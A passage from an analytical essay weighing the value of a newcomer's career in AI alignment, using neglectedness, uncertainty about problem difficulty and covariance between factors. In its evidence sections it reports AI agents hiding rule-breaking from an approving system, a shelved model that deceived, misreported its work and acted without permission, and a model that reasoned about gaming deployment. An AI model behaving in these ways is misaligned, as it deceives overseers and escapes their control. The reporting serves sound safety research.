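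Analyses often don't follow the guidance. Marsh, Sculpher and colleagues (2018) report in *The use of MCDA in HTA* that more than 40 per cent of analyses meant to inform decisions about which treatments to fund include cost-effectiveness alongside cost or effectiveness. They recommend redefining or removing overlapping criteria. Where some overlap is unavoidable, they suggest running the analysis once with each overlapping criterion to see whether the result changes. The Center for Global Development's *Global Health Development Value Frameworks* makes a similar criticism of the framework for choosing investments at Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries.

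Adding scores causes a further problem when the value of one criterion depends on another. In one framework that Marsh and Sculpher's group examined, a placebo with no effect on health could score up to 0.914 out of 1 by doing well on every other criterion. They cite Alec Morton's test that a completely ineffective treatment should never win. Multiplying scores passes this test because a zero in any factor makes the product zero.

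The three-factor framework multiplies its factors, so a hopeless problem scores zero overall as long as people are willing to enter a zero for tractability. 80,000 Hours adds scores, but they are logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the factors. But its lowest tractability score still represents solving 0.01 per cent of the problem with each doubling of effort, so anyone who gives a hopeless problem that score credits it with some progress.

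The headcount formula can fail Morton's test too. As *w* approaches zero, the value of a directed newcomer grows without limit. At a weight of 0.001, the field of 600 has an effective headcount of 0.6, and one directed newcomer would raise its effort by 167 per cent. The formula is meant for much smaller additions, and logarithmic returns are doubtful so close to zero effort. Someone who thinks that almost nobody in alignment does useful work should also ask whether useful work is possible. If it isn't, *v* is zero as well, and the research is worth nothing however neglected it looks.

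### What decides a newcomer's relevance

Supervision is probably the largest constraint on a junior researcher, who usually works on whatever a senior colleague understands well enough to supervise. Suppose the student's average of 0.05 comes from 30 people whose work is wholly relevant and 570 whose work is irrelevant. If she is equally likely to end up with any of the 600, her expected relevance weight is 0.05. If she has an even chance of joining one of the 30, the expected weight is 0.5, and her expected value is ten times that of an average newcomer. But if she joins one of the 30 and that person gives up a fifth of their time to train her, her net contribution in that period is 0.8 rather than 1.

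Hiring matters because a newcomer can only take a job that exists. If every organisation grows in proportion to its present size, new staff will on average be as relevant as current staff. Even a newcomer who gets a job with one of the 30 may add little if an equally good applicant would otherwise have taken it. Her contribution is then the difference between her work and what the other applicant would have done in the job, plus whatever the other applicant does instead.

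A donor can choose a research group directly, so money may be easier to direct than a career. But if another funder would have funded the same group and now spends that money across the whole field, the donation is only as relevant as an average grant. A donor who wants to claim *v* = 1 needs to show that the group would otherwise have gone without the money, and that it can hire people who will do the relevant work.

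People also have to agree on which work is relevant, or at least have some way to find out. Suppose four groups of pessimists each think a different 5 per cent of the field is relevant, exactly one group is right, and nobody can tell which. A newcomer who commits fully to one group's programme has an expected relevance weight of 0.25, which makes her worth five times as much as an average newcomer, although each group would tell her the factor was 20.

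Cotton-Barratt found wide disagreement even among colleagues. Five researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated how relevant current work would be if AI came soon, compared with its relevance if AI came later. Their answers ranged from 0.5 to 3, so they disagreed even about which kind of work was more relevant. Their estimates of the ratio of total resources for the later problem to those for the sooner one ranged from 1.4 to 30. The median estimates implied that extra work for early AI was about three times as valuable, but Cotton-Barratt warned that using a different person's numbers could reverse the conclusion. Five people are a small sample, but their disagreement is a reason not to treat *v* as a detail.

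The student could get some evidence by looking up the last 20 people who entered the field with backgrounds and intentions like hers and seeing what they now work on. If three of them do work she considers relevant, 0.15 is a better starting estimate than 1, and the twentyfold gain becomes threefold. She can raise the 0.15 if she already has an offer from a group she believes in.

She should also be careful not to count her choice of problems twice when she scores her personal fit. 80,000 Hours scores fit separately and suggests that the best people in a field often have 10 to 100 times the median person's impact, but part of that advantage may come from choosing better problems. If she has already set *v* to 1 because she chooses problems well, her fit score should cover only how productively she works on them.

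### A unit check for both fields

Every estimate of neglectedness gives a value per person or per fully relevant person. An estimate based on effective headcount gives the value of one fully relevant person, so the student must multiply it by her own relevance weight before using it to choose a career. An estimate based on nominal headcount gives the value of an average newcomer if returns are logarithmic.

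Suppose importance times tractability is the same for alignment and governance. If 600 people work on alignment at a weight of 0.05 and 500 work on governance at an invented weight of 0.3, the effective headcounts are 30 and 150.

| Unit for alignment | Unit for governance | Value in alignment divided by value in governance |
|---|---|---|
| Average newcomer | Average newcomer | 0.83 |
| Fully relevant person | Fully relevant person | 5 |
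| Fully relevant person | Average newcomer | 17 |

The ratio of 17 compares a directed alignment researcher with an average governance worker. It is correct for someone who would be directed in alignment and average in governance. More often, people get it by examining the alignment headcount critically while taking the governance headcount at face value.

A person choosing between the fields needs to estimate her own relevance weight in each. If the student expects 0.1 in alignment and 0.6 in governance, she would raise effective effort by 0.33 per cent in alignment and 0.4 per cent in governance. Her increase would be slightly larger in governance, even though the increase from one fully relevant person would be five times as large in alignment.

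## Replacing a single difficulty estimate with a distribution

A newcomer's relevance weight determines how much effort she adds to a field. The effect of that effort depends on how much relevant work alignment needs in total. The calculations so far have used a single invented figure, 6,000 person-years. Nobody knows the real figure, perhaps not even to within a factor of ten. That uncertainty changes the value of one more person's work even if the best guess stays the same.

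### All-or-nothing problems

In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, Fin Moorhouse, writing as finm (2024), suggests that open questions in alignment can resemble Fermat's last theorem. Ninety-nine of the 100 steps in a proof are worth far less than all 100, and nobody could have said beforehand whether the proof would take six months or three centuries. Moorhouse's other examples are easier to plan for. A cash transfer to someone in extreme poverty does some good even if no more money follows, and although a half-built railway is useless, engineers can estimate the cost of finishing it fairly well. Attempts to change policy can also resemble the theorem, since a bill either passes or fails.

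Suppose the rest of the world will do 3,000 researcher-years of relevant alignment work before anyone builds dangerously capable systems, and the graduate student's group could add 300 (these numbers are invented). If she is certain that alignment needs 3,200 researcher-years, she will conclude that the group's work would turn failure into success. If she is certain that it needs 5,000, she will conclude that the work would make no difference. Her estimate of the work's value therefore changes completely between two guesses that differ by less than a factor of two.

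Moorhouse sometimes hears people argue that because the world isn't on track to solve a problem and a focused push would probably solve it, nearly all the value of a solution depends on that push. Moorhouse admits that hardly anyone puts it so baldly. But people who believe something close to it will overestimate the chance that their own community's work determines whether the problem is solved.

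### Why belief should be roughly flat on a log scale

In the threshold model, people solve a problem all at once when they have put in *D* units of work. Cotton-Barratt offers a test for whether someone knows even the order of magnitude of *D*. She doesn't if there is no number *X* for which she gives *D* more than a 30 per cent chance of lying between *X* and 10*X*. (The 30 per cent is adjustable.)

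Her belief can be drawn as a curve over possible difficulties, on a scale where each tenfold band has the same width. Because she is so unsure, the curve is smooth and has no narrow peak. It probably has a single hump, unless she has several distinct ideas about how a solution might come. A flat line is a close approximation to a low, smooth hump over its central range. In Cotton-Barratt's example, the flat line is never off by much more than a factor of two in that range.

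Statisticians call a belief log-uniform if it is exactly flat on this scale between a lowest plausible difficulty, *L*, and a highest, *H*. The chance that *R* units of work are enough is then

$$P(D \le R) = \frac{\ln(R/L)}{\ln(H/L)}$$

Doubling *R* adds ln 2 / ln(*H*/*L*) to this chance, whatever the starting value of *R*. The logarithmic returns here come purely from not knowing how hard one problem is. One extra unit of work adds 1/(*R* ln(*H*/*L*)), which contains the same 1/*R* factor as the neglectedness ratio.

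A person who knew nothing about the scale of the problem would reach nearly the same result. Cotton-Barratt shows that after *z* units of work without success, her belief about the difficulty should follow a Pareto distribution, and the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/*z*. The constant α describes how quickly very large difficulties become less likely. Few people have an intuition for α, but most can name a highest plausible difficulty, so the flat version is easier to use.

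Cotton-Barratt states the limits of this approach. The curve can't be flat everywhere, because the probabilities would never add up to one. It also can't be assumed flat near a known bound. If a solution needs one insight of unknown difficulty and then 1,000 units of routine work, the first 1,000 units have no chance of succeeding, and the possible difficulties may bunch just above that figure. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units, the curve has a spike at 100,000, because people can always fall back on that method. Alignment could have a minimum difficulty if any solution needs years of testing on real systems. It's harder to think of a slow, reliable method that would set a maximum.

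The formula also assumes that a solution exists. In a reply under *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt corrects for this by multiplying the result by the probability that the problem is solvable.

### What a wider range does to the estimate

Moorhouse uses the log-uniform belief to calculate what extra work is worth. If the rest of the world will do *R* units and a group adds *r*, the chance that the group's work makes the difference is

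$$\frac{\ln\left(\frac{R+r}{R}\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{H}{L}\right)}$$

This is the width of the gap between *R* and *R* + *r*, as a share of the whole plausible range, with both measured on a log scale. For *R* = 3,000 researcher-years and *r* = 300:

| Belief about the work alignment needs (researcher-years) | Chance that the extra 300 make the difference |
|---|---|
| Exactly 3,200 | 100 per cent |
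| Exactly 5,000 | 0 |
| Between 2,200 and 4,400 | 14 per cent |
| Between 1,000 and 10,000 | 4.1 per cent |
| Between 100 and 100,000 | 1.4 per cent |

If the difficulty is known only to within a factor of two, as it might be for a railway, the chance already falls from 100 per cent to 14 per cent. Beyond a certain point, more uncertainty lowers the chance only a little. Bounds of 10 and 10 million would still give 0.7 per cent.

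In the last two rows, the world has almost the same chance of succeeding without the group, 48 and 49 per cent, but the group's work is three times as valuable under the narrower belief. So two people who agree on the risk and the headcount can differ threefold on the value of joining, only because one is more confident about the difficulty.

The widest range in the table puts a third of its probability in each tenfold band. That is slightly too much for someone who holds this range to count as not knowing the order of magnitude under the 30 per cent test. With this range, each doubling of effort solves an expected 10 per cent of the problem, the baseline Kwa chose for a typical problem.

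For people in this position, Moorhouse recommends what he calls moderate fatalism, which means accepting that they probably won't make the difference and doing the work anyway because even a small chance justifies it. The 1.4 per cent comes to about 0.005 percentage points per researcher-year, which is a lot if the alternative is human extinction.

The model leaves out any value a partial solution may have, and *r* has to be the net addition, after allowing for anyone the group attracts to the field or displaces from it. *R* is also a guess. Suppose the rest of the world is equally likely to do 1,000 or 9,000 researcher-years. With the widest range, the extra 300 researcher-years make the difference with a probability of 3.8 per cent in the first case and 0.5 per cent in the second, or 2.1 per cent on average. Using the average of 5,000 gives only 0.8 per cent. A point estimate of other people's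 effort therefore tends to understate the value of extra work.

Past failure also counts as evidence. If the field has already done 1,000 researcher-years without solving alignment, the student can rule out difficulties below 1,000 and spread her belief over the range from 1,000 to 100,000. The chance that 3,000 will be enough falls from 49 to 24 per cent. But the chance that the extra 300 make the difference rises from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent, because she has ruled out some of the cases in which alignment would be solved without her. Cotton-Barratt says this update applies only if people can recognise success when they have it, which is a demanding condition for alignment.

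### Point estimates that are too gloomy

Cotton-Barratt replied to Moorhouse, noting that a point estimate can also make work look less valuable than it is. The student who is certain that alignment needs 5,000 researcher-years would give up. If she allowed for some chance that it is easier, she would see that the group's work could decide the outcome. Moorhouse agreed.

Cotton-Barratt also thinks that extra effort often makes a solution come sooner rather than affecting whether the problem is ever solved. People who keep working on a solvable problem will usually solve it eventually. In Cotton-Barratt's earlier formula, the time saved is the amount of extra work divided by the field's yearly effort when the solution is found. The group's 300 researcher-years would save half a year if the field were then doing 600 a year, but only about five weeks if it had grown to 3,000 a year.

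Moorhouse's model contains no dates and assumes that the solution has to arrive by some deadline. That seems right for alignment, since a solution is no use after a catastrophe, but nobody knows when the deadline is. If the group brings the solution forward by half a year, its work makes the difference if developers would have built dangerously capable systems during that half-year. If the chance of that is 4 per cent, the work has a 4 per cent chance of mattering. So even someone who is sure that a solution will come eventually has reason to want it sooner.

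### From levels of difficulty to probabilities

Few people have a direct sense of how many researcher-years alignment needs, so it may be easier to ask which methods would be enough. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, described a range of possibilities from trivially easy to impossible. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) turned that range into a scale. Each level is defined by what would suffice to align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the world).

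| Level | What would be enough | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training without clearly bad goals | Easy |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback | Easy |
| 3 | Human feedback extended with feedback from AI systems | Easy |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: methods that let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided | Middle |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have improved | Middle |
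| 6 | Oversight with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings | Middle |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain | Middle |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise | Hard |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning | Hard |
| 10 | Nothing | Hard |

The three groups come from a follow-up article, *How difficult is AI alignment*. Up to level 3, a system that behaves well under careful testing is probably safe. From level 4, a system may behave well because it has learned what people want to see. From level 8, dangerous behaviour appears too suddenly, or too late, for experiments on weaker systems to help.

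In a comment on Martin's essay, Stephen McAleese recommends that readers assign a probability to each difficulty level. He thinks this makes people consider several concrete scenarios, which a single probability of doom doesn't. The level numbers only rank difficulty, though. Martin suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8, so level 8 isn't necessarily twice as hard as level 4, and an average level of 5.3 would have no clear meaning.

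Commenters also disagreed about the order of the levels. John Wentworth would put plain prompting last among the easy levels. He thought it could still work where training on human feedback fails, because human feedback rewards a model for fooling the people who give it. Another commenter described a future in which alignment methods work well past human-level AI and then gradually fail around 2100. The commenter placed this at level 8 or above, while Martin thought such a failure could occur at level 2. Two people who expect the same future could therefore put their probability six levels apart. Joseph Bloom doubted that anyone should define difficulty by its solutions before seeing the systems. Martin accepted that the scale is meant more to orient people in governance and strategy than to describe reality.

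The student needs only three broad scenarios, as long as she says how much work each one requires. Suppose the easy levels need less than 1,000 researcher-years, the middle ones between 1,000 and 10,000, and the hard ones more than 10,000 or an infinite amount. With everyone else contributing 3,000 researcher-years, the extra 300 can matter only in the middle scenario, where they make the difference 4.1 per cent of the time. The next table applies this to three sets of invented probabilities.

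| | Easy | Middle | Hard | Chance of success without the group | Chance that the group makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70 per cent | 25 per cent | 5 per cent | 82 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| Undecided | 30 per cent | 50 per cent | 20 per cent | 54 per cent | 2.1 per cent |
| Pessimist | 5 per cent | 25 per cent | 70 per cent | 17 per cent | 1.0 per cent |

The optimist and the pessimist agree on the value of the group's work, though they disagree about nearly everything else. An optimist who gradually became a pessimist would first raise her estimate of that value and later lower it. She therefore can't determine whether to raise or lower her estimate just from learning that alignment is harder than she thought.

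The middle scenario is decisive here only because the field will have done about 3,000 researcher-years of work by the deadline. If that figure were 30,000, the field would solve the middle scenario without help, and extra work could matter only in the hard one. The student should look for difficulties close to the amount of work the field will do in time, wherever they fall on the scale.

In the hard scenario, the value of the research may also be negative rather than zero. Martin argues that an inadequate alignment method will still make a system look aligned in the short term, and may make it more capable and easier to sell. Improving such a method could hide the problem and raise the risk. This explains a common complaint in the field, in Martin's words, that "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities". Since the difficulty level is unknown, nobody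 can tell which research the complaint correctly describes.

### Disagreement between experts

If experts' best guesses run from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, the student shouldn't use those figures as the bounds of her range. Their spread measures how much the experts disagree with one another, but she needs to know how unsure each expert is.

Suppose one expert thinks the difficulty lies between 100 and 10,000 researcher-years, with a median of 1,000, and another thinks it lies between 1,000 and 100,000, with a median of 10,000. Both spread their probability evenly on a log scale. Each expert gives the extra 300 researcher-years a 2.1 per cent chance of making the difference, so a student who trusts them equally should use 2.1 per cent. If she takes the two medians as the bounds of her own distribution, she gets 4.1 per cent, about twice either expert's estimate.

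The error can be larger. If ten experts all gave a median of 3,000, the medians would have no spread, and the student would be back to a point estimate even if every expert thought the difficulty could be anywhere between 100 and 100,000. She needs each expert's whole distribution, which a survey that publishes only medians can't supply. She should then average the distributions, weighted by how much she trusts each expert. *How difficult is AI alignment* graphs four views as distributions, each with its own curve over the ten levels, though the curves are only examples.

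### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A finding should change these probabilities to the extent that it is more likely in some scenarios than in others. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides one of the better recent reasons for optimism. In the study, AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception, caving to a user's false beliefs and leaking private information. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

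The agents made progress on all ten failures. The best methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate run, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, as the paper acknowledges, because the people couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

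This should make the student only a little more optimistic. Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure, and left out harder work such as scalable oversight, where people may not notice a mistake. In a world at level 6 or 8, the same methods would probably still improve the same benchmarks. Cotton-Barratt notes that one part of a problem may contain nearly all of its difficulty, in which case progress on the other parts is little evidence of how hard the whole problem is. Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by the agents in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide rule-breaking from the system that approved each method.

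The result may be better evidence about how much effort will go into alignment than about how difficult it is. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. If agents like these raised the rest of the world's relevant work from 3,000 to 30,000 researcher-years, alignment would be more likely to succeed, but each additional human researcher would matter less. Another 300 researcher-years from people would turn failure into success about 0.14 per cent of the time under the widest range, a tenth of the earlier figure.

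There is other encouraging evidence about the middle levels. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, with a caveat about the amount of effort involved.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, is evidence for greater difficulty. A Reuters story carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help.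 A leading developer using its current methods therefore made a more capable model and found it less well aligned than the one before, which is less likely to happen if ordinary training is enough for alignment.

But it isn't strong evidence for the hard scenario, because the tests caught the problem, and the distinctive danger from level 4 upwards is that a system passes them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, and better tuning might improve the balance. A false report about completed work could come from careless feedback, which is an easy problem, or from a model that has learned to please its evaluators. It isn't clear from the press accounts which it was. The decision also followed a summer of security incidents, so OpenAI may have set a stricter standard than it would have a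 year earlier.

The student can combine the two cases by estimating how likely each case was in each scenario. Her numbers are invented, and she treats the cases as independent within each scenario.

| | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 30 per cent | 50 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Chance of the automated-research result | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a model like GPT-6.1 Astra failing its tests | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
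| Probability after both | 23 per cent | 57 per cent | 20 per cent |

She multiplies down each column and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The chance that the group makes the difference rises from 2.1 to 2.4 per cent. She uses these new probabilities wherever her estimate depends on difficulty, and doesn't use the same two stories to adjust the risk or the headcount again.

The shift is small because neither case involves the systems that worry her most. The agents worked on failures that people can already measure, and OpenAI's tests found faults in a model that people could still evaluate. Neither case has yet shown whether training will still work on a system that understands its evaluators better than they understand it.

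### What it is worth to know the difficulty

Since most evidence moves the probabilities so little, research that moved them a lot could be valuable. Martin observes that choosing a strategy would be far simpler if people knew which scenario they were in, because a strategy that is necessary if alignment is easy can be disastrous if it is hard.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a funder gives even odds to an easier and a harder world, and must choose between refining current methods and paying for theory. Refining current methods lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points in the easier world but raises it by 1 point in the harder one, because it hides problems. Theory has no effect in the easier world and lowers the risk by 0.8 points in the harder one. Refining current methods is the better bet because it lowers the risk by 0.5 points on average, compared with 0.4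 for theory.

If the funder could find out which world it is in before choosing, the expected reduction would be half of 2 plus half of 0.8, or 1.4 points. That knowledge is worth 0.9 points, more than either programme is expected to achieve without it. A study that is right 75 per cent of the time would still be worth about 0.4 points. One that is right only 52 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because the funder would refine current methods whatever the study found.

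Much safety testing may be closer to the 52 per cent study than to the 75 per cent one. People would expect a model to score well on a benchmark in both worlds. The follow-up to Martin's scale argues that the resources needed to check whether a method works rise steeply with the level, and that at high levels even realistic simulations of deployment could give a false sense of security. A failure that researchers provoke can also be hard to interpret. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, told OpenAI's o1-preview to put one goal above everything else. The model reasoned that it should choose the answer that would get it deployed, so that it could pursue the goal afterwards. According to the article, this behaviour shows signs of level 4 or higher. But the test was artificial and lacked many of the usual safeguards, so it shows that such reasoning is possible, not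 how often it would arise by itself.

The article suggests measuring how much more complex training feedback has to become as systems take on more powerful tasks. The easier scenarios become more likely if modest improvements in feedback keep much more capable systems reliable, and the harder ones if the required complexity rises steeply. Researchers can also train models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether current methods detect and remove the fault. Transformer reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls such models "a testing ground for iteration". A method that fails on a planted fault is unlikely to work on one researchers don't know about. Success is weaker evidence, since a planted fault may be easier to remove than a natural one.

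It also matters whether the evidence convinces other people. Martin thinks that in a very hard world, testing and interpretability would be useful mainly for demonstrating how hard the problem is and building support for stopping. A private hunch couldn't do that, even if it were correct. At level 8 or above, the decisive evidence may not exist until the systems have been built, so some of the uncertainty will remain no matter how much work goes into reducing it.

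The student therefore has to use several scenarios throughout her comparison. Moorhouse warns that averaging the risk, the tractability and the headcount over the scenarios and then multiplying the averages can give badly wrong results when the factors depend on one another.

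## Calculating each factor by scenario so that correlations are kept

Moorhouse illustrates the problem with a game. A mastermind designs two puzzles. One pays $1,000, but a player has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of solving it within an hour. The other pays $1, and a player has a better than 99 per cent chance of solving it. The mastermind flips a coin to choose which puzzle goes into a box, and the player, without knowing which was chosen, decides whether to spend an hour on it.

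The hour is worth about $1 whichever puzzle is in the box, because a 0.1 per cent chance of $1,000 is worth $1 and a near-certain $1 is worth slightly less. Multiplying the mean reward of $500.50 by the mean chance of success, about 50 per cent, gives about $250. That figure is too high because it combines the hard puzzle's reward with the easy puzzle's chance of success, and neither puzzle offers both. (Moorhouse's post gives $5,000.50 for the mean reward and roughly $2,500 for the product, a slip that doesn't affect the point.)

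The graduate student's position is similar. If alignment is hard, there is a large risk to remove, but research removes it slowly. If alignment is easy, research goes quickly, but there is little risk left.

### The covariance rule

For two uncertain quantities *X* and *Y*, the mean of the product is

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

The covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. It is the average, over all cases, of one quantity's difference from its mean multiplied by the other's difference from its mean. The product of the means equals the mean of the product only when the covariance is zero, which is when the quantities are uncorrelated. In the game, the covariance is about −$247, which cancels nearly all of the $248 obtained by multiplying the means.

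For importance (*I*), tractability (*T*) and neglectedness (*N*), with bars for means, the formula has more terms:

$$E[ITN] = \bar I\,\bar T\,\bar N + \bar T\,\mathrm{Cov}(I,N) + \bar N\,\mathrm{Cov}(I,T) + \bar I\,\mathrm{Cov}(T,N) + E[(I-\bar I)(T-\bar T)(N-\bar N)]$$

If alignment is harder, importance and neglectedness are usually higher and tractability is lower. Cov(*I*, *N*) is therefore positive, and leaving it out makes the value too low. The two covariances that involve tractability are negative, and leaving them out makes the value too high. The last term, which involves all three factors, can have either sign. All four corrections disappear if the factors are independent, but the last term could remain if each pair is merely uncorrelated.

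### A worked example with three scenarios

All the numbers in this table are invented. Importance is the chance of a catastrophe that alignment research could in principle remove, and tractability is the percentage of that risk that a 1 per cent increase in relevant effort would remove. The last two rows show how much one extra person lowers the chance of catastrophe, in millionths.

| | Easy | Middle | Hard | Mean |
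|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Importance | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.266 |
| Tractability | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.133 |
| Effective headcount | 600 | 240 | 30 | 285 |
| Neglectedness (1 / headcount) | 0.0017 | 0.0042 | 0.0333 | 0.0122 |
| Value of a directed newcomer | 10 | 83 | 200 | 96 |
| Value of an average newcomer | 10 | 33 | 10 | 19 |

In each scenario, a directed newcomer's value is importance times tractability, divided by the effective headcount. For an average newcomer, the relevance weights cancel, so the divisor is 600 in every scenario.

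Multiplying the three means (0.266 × 0.133 × 0.0122) gives 430 in a million. Estimating scenario by scenario gives 96 in a million for a directed newcomer and 19 in a million for an average one, so multiplying the means gives results about 4.5 and 22 times too high, respectively.

The covariance terms account for the whole difference in the directed newcomer's case:

| Term | Millionths |
|---|---|
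| Product of the three means | 430 |
| Importance and neglectedness rise together | +413 |
| Importance rises as tractability falls | −289 |
| Neglectedness rises as tractability falls | −320 |
| All three factors together | −138 |
| Correct mean | 96 |

For an average newcomer, the factor of 22 has two sources. Using 0.0122 for neglectedness instead of 1/600 treats her as a directed newcomer, which multiplies her estimated value by 7.3. Ignoring the correlation between importance and tractability multiplies it by another factor of 3.

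The student's original reasoning, which accounted for difficulty in the risk and the headcount but not in tractability, was worse than the shortcut. With these numbers, she would multiply an importance of 0.6 by the mean tractability of 0.133 and divide by 30 to get 2,660 in a million. That is about 138 times the value of an average newcomer and 28 times that of a directed one. Even if she were certain that alignment is hard, a directed newcomer would be worth only 200 in a million.

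### When the shortcut gives too low a value

Suppose that tractability is 0.133 in every scenario, and only the risk and the headcount depend on difficulty. The two negative covariances disappear, leaving the positive one between importance and neglectedness. A directed newcomer now lowers the chance of catastrophe by 844 in a million, but the shortcut still gives 430, about half the true value. (For an average newcomer the correct figure is 59, so the shortcut is still about seven times too high.)

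Reducing the shortcut's result by a standard amount won't correct it, because the result can be too high or too low depending on how steeply tractability falls as alignment gets harder. People tend to have the least evidence about that.

Averaging the headcounts before inverting them causes a separate error. The mean effective headcount is 285, and 1/285 is 0.0035. The mean of the three inverses is 0.0122, about 3.5 times as large, mostly because of the scenario with only 30 relevant researchers. The mean of the inverses is the right figure for a directed newcomer, since neglectedness is defined by what one more person adds.

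Multiplying mean importance by mean tractability and dividing by the mean headcount of 285 gives 124 in a million. This is only about 30 per cent above the correct 96 because two errors happen to partly cancel. Ignoring the correlations makes the estimate too high, and averaging the headcounts makes it too low. If tractability were 0.133 in every scenario, the same method would still give 124, although the correct value would be 844.

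The shortcut's estimate can also change by the wrong amount when the student's beliefs change. Suppose the student becomes more pessimistic and moves 20 percentage points of probability from the easy scenario to the hard one. The shortcut's estimate rises from 430 to 530 in a million. The value of an average newcomer doesn't change, because she is worth 10 in a million in both the easy and the hard scenario. A directed newcomer's value rises from 96 to 134 in a million.

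### Why little-worked scenarios can dominate

The hard scenario provides 62 per cent of a directed newcomer's value, even though it has a probability of only 30 per cent and research makes very slow progress in it. The easy scenario provides 3 per cent. Importance times tractability is 0.006 in both, so the whole difference comes from dividing by 30 in the hard scenario and by 600 in the easy one. For an average newcomer, the middle scenario provides 69 per cent of the value and the other two about 16 per cent each.

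The threefold advantage for work on early AI in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report arose in the same way. Eight colleagues estimated, at the median, that human-level AI was only 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the 50 years after that. But they also estimated, at the median, that the later problem would receive ten times the total resources of the early one, and that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem as to the later one. Multiplying 0.22 by 10 and by 1.5 gives 3.3.

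That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that the work on each problem grows exponentially and a 1 per cent boost today leaves the total 1 per cent higher from then on. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done, which by the median estimate was three times as much for the later problem. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The student could make a similar adjustment. If her joining the field today would attract others to the most relevant work, dividing by the present 30 researchers leaves out part of her contribution.

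The report also recommends averaging the inverse of the resources, for the same reason that 0.0122 is the right figure in the example. It warns against averaging ratios, and its own data show why. The five estimates of the ratio of the later problem's resources to the early problem's were 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30, with a mean of about 13. If each colleague had stated the same estimate as the early problem's resources divided by the later problem's, the mean would be 0.22, which implies a ratio of 4.6. Anyone comparing two fields should therefore average the value of work in each field before dividing.

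People may be reluctant to prepare for an unlikely scenario even when the calculation supports doing so. Cotton-Barratt points out that someone who gives early AI a 1 per cent chance and spends a career preparing for it has a 99 per cent chance of looking as if they wasted their time. In the alignment example, a researcher who prepares for the hard scenario has a 70 per cent chance of preparing for the wrong one.

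The figure of 96 in a million assumes that a directed newcomer's work is fully relevant in every scenario, but she has to choose a research agenda, which may be less relevant in some scenarios than in others. Suppose that any alignment work helps in the easy scenario, but work suited to the hard scenario is useless in the middle one. Work suited to the hard scenario is then worth 63 in a million, and work suited only to the middle scenario is worth 36. These are about 3.3 and 1.9 times an average newcomer's 19.

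The preference for the hard scenario depends heavily on its tractability of 0.01, and nobody has measured anything like that. People with the strongest case for ignoring most of the field have the estimates that depend most on this number, which they can't check. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.03, the value of work suited to the hard scenario rises from 9 in a million to 183, while an average newcomer's value rises only from 17 to 25.

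### Correlated inputs in health economics

Health economists have a similar problem when they estimate whether a treatment is worth its cost. In a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, they draw a value for every uncertain input, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. If they draw each input independently, many runs will combine values that wouldn't occur together.

Ades, Claxton and Sculpher (2006), in *Evidence synthesis, parameter correlation and probabilistic sensitivity analysis*, explain that the evidence often creates these correlations, because a study may provide information about several inputs combined. For instance, if a trial reports only the total rate of two side effects, a high rate for one implies a low rate for the other. They solve this by drawing all the inputs together from a joint distribution, which describes how likely each combination is. They argue that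 analysts need to do this to estimate the expected costs and benefits as well as the uncertainty around them.

Correlation between inputs can change a model's results substantially. Neine and Curran (2020), in *An Algorithm to Generate Correlated Input-Parameters*, describe a way to draw inputs with any chosen degree of correlation. When they varied most of the inputs in a cost-effectiveness model with no correlation, 90 per cent of their simulations put the cost of an extra year of healthy life below $38,000. With a correlation of 0.9, that limit rose to $58,000. But a single correlation figure may not describe the relationship between inputs well enough. *Incorporating Dependence Between Model Parameters in Uncertainty Analyses* (2017), a conference abstract, reports data that fitted neither independence nor the standard bell-shaped joint distribution, and recommends that analysts routinely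 check how their inputs vary together.

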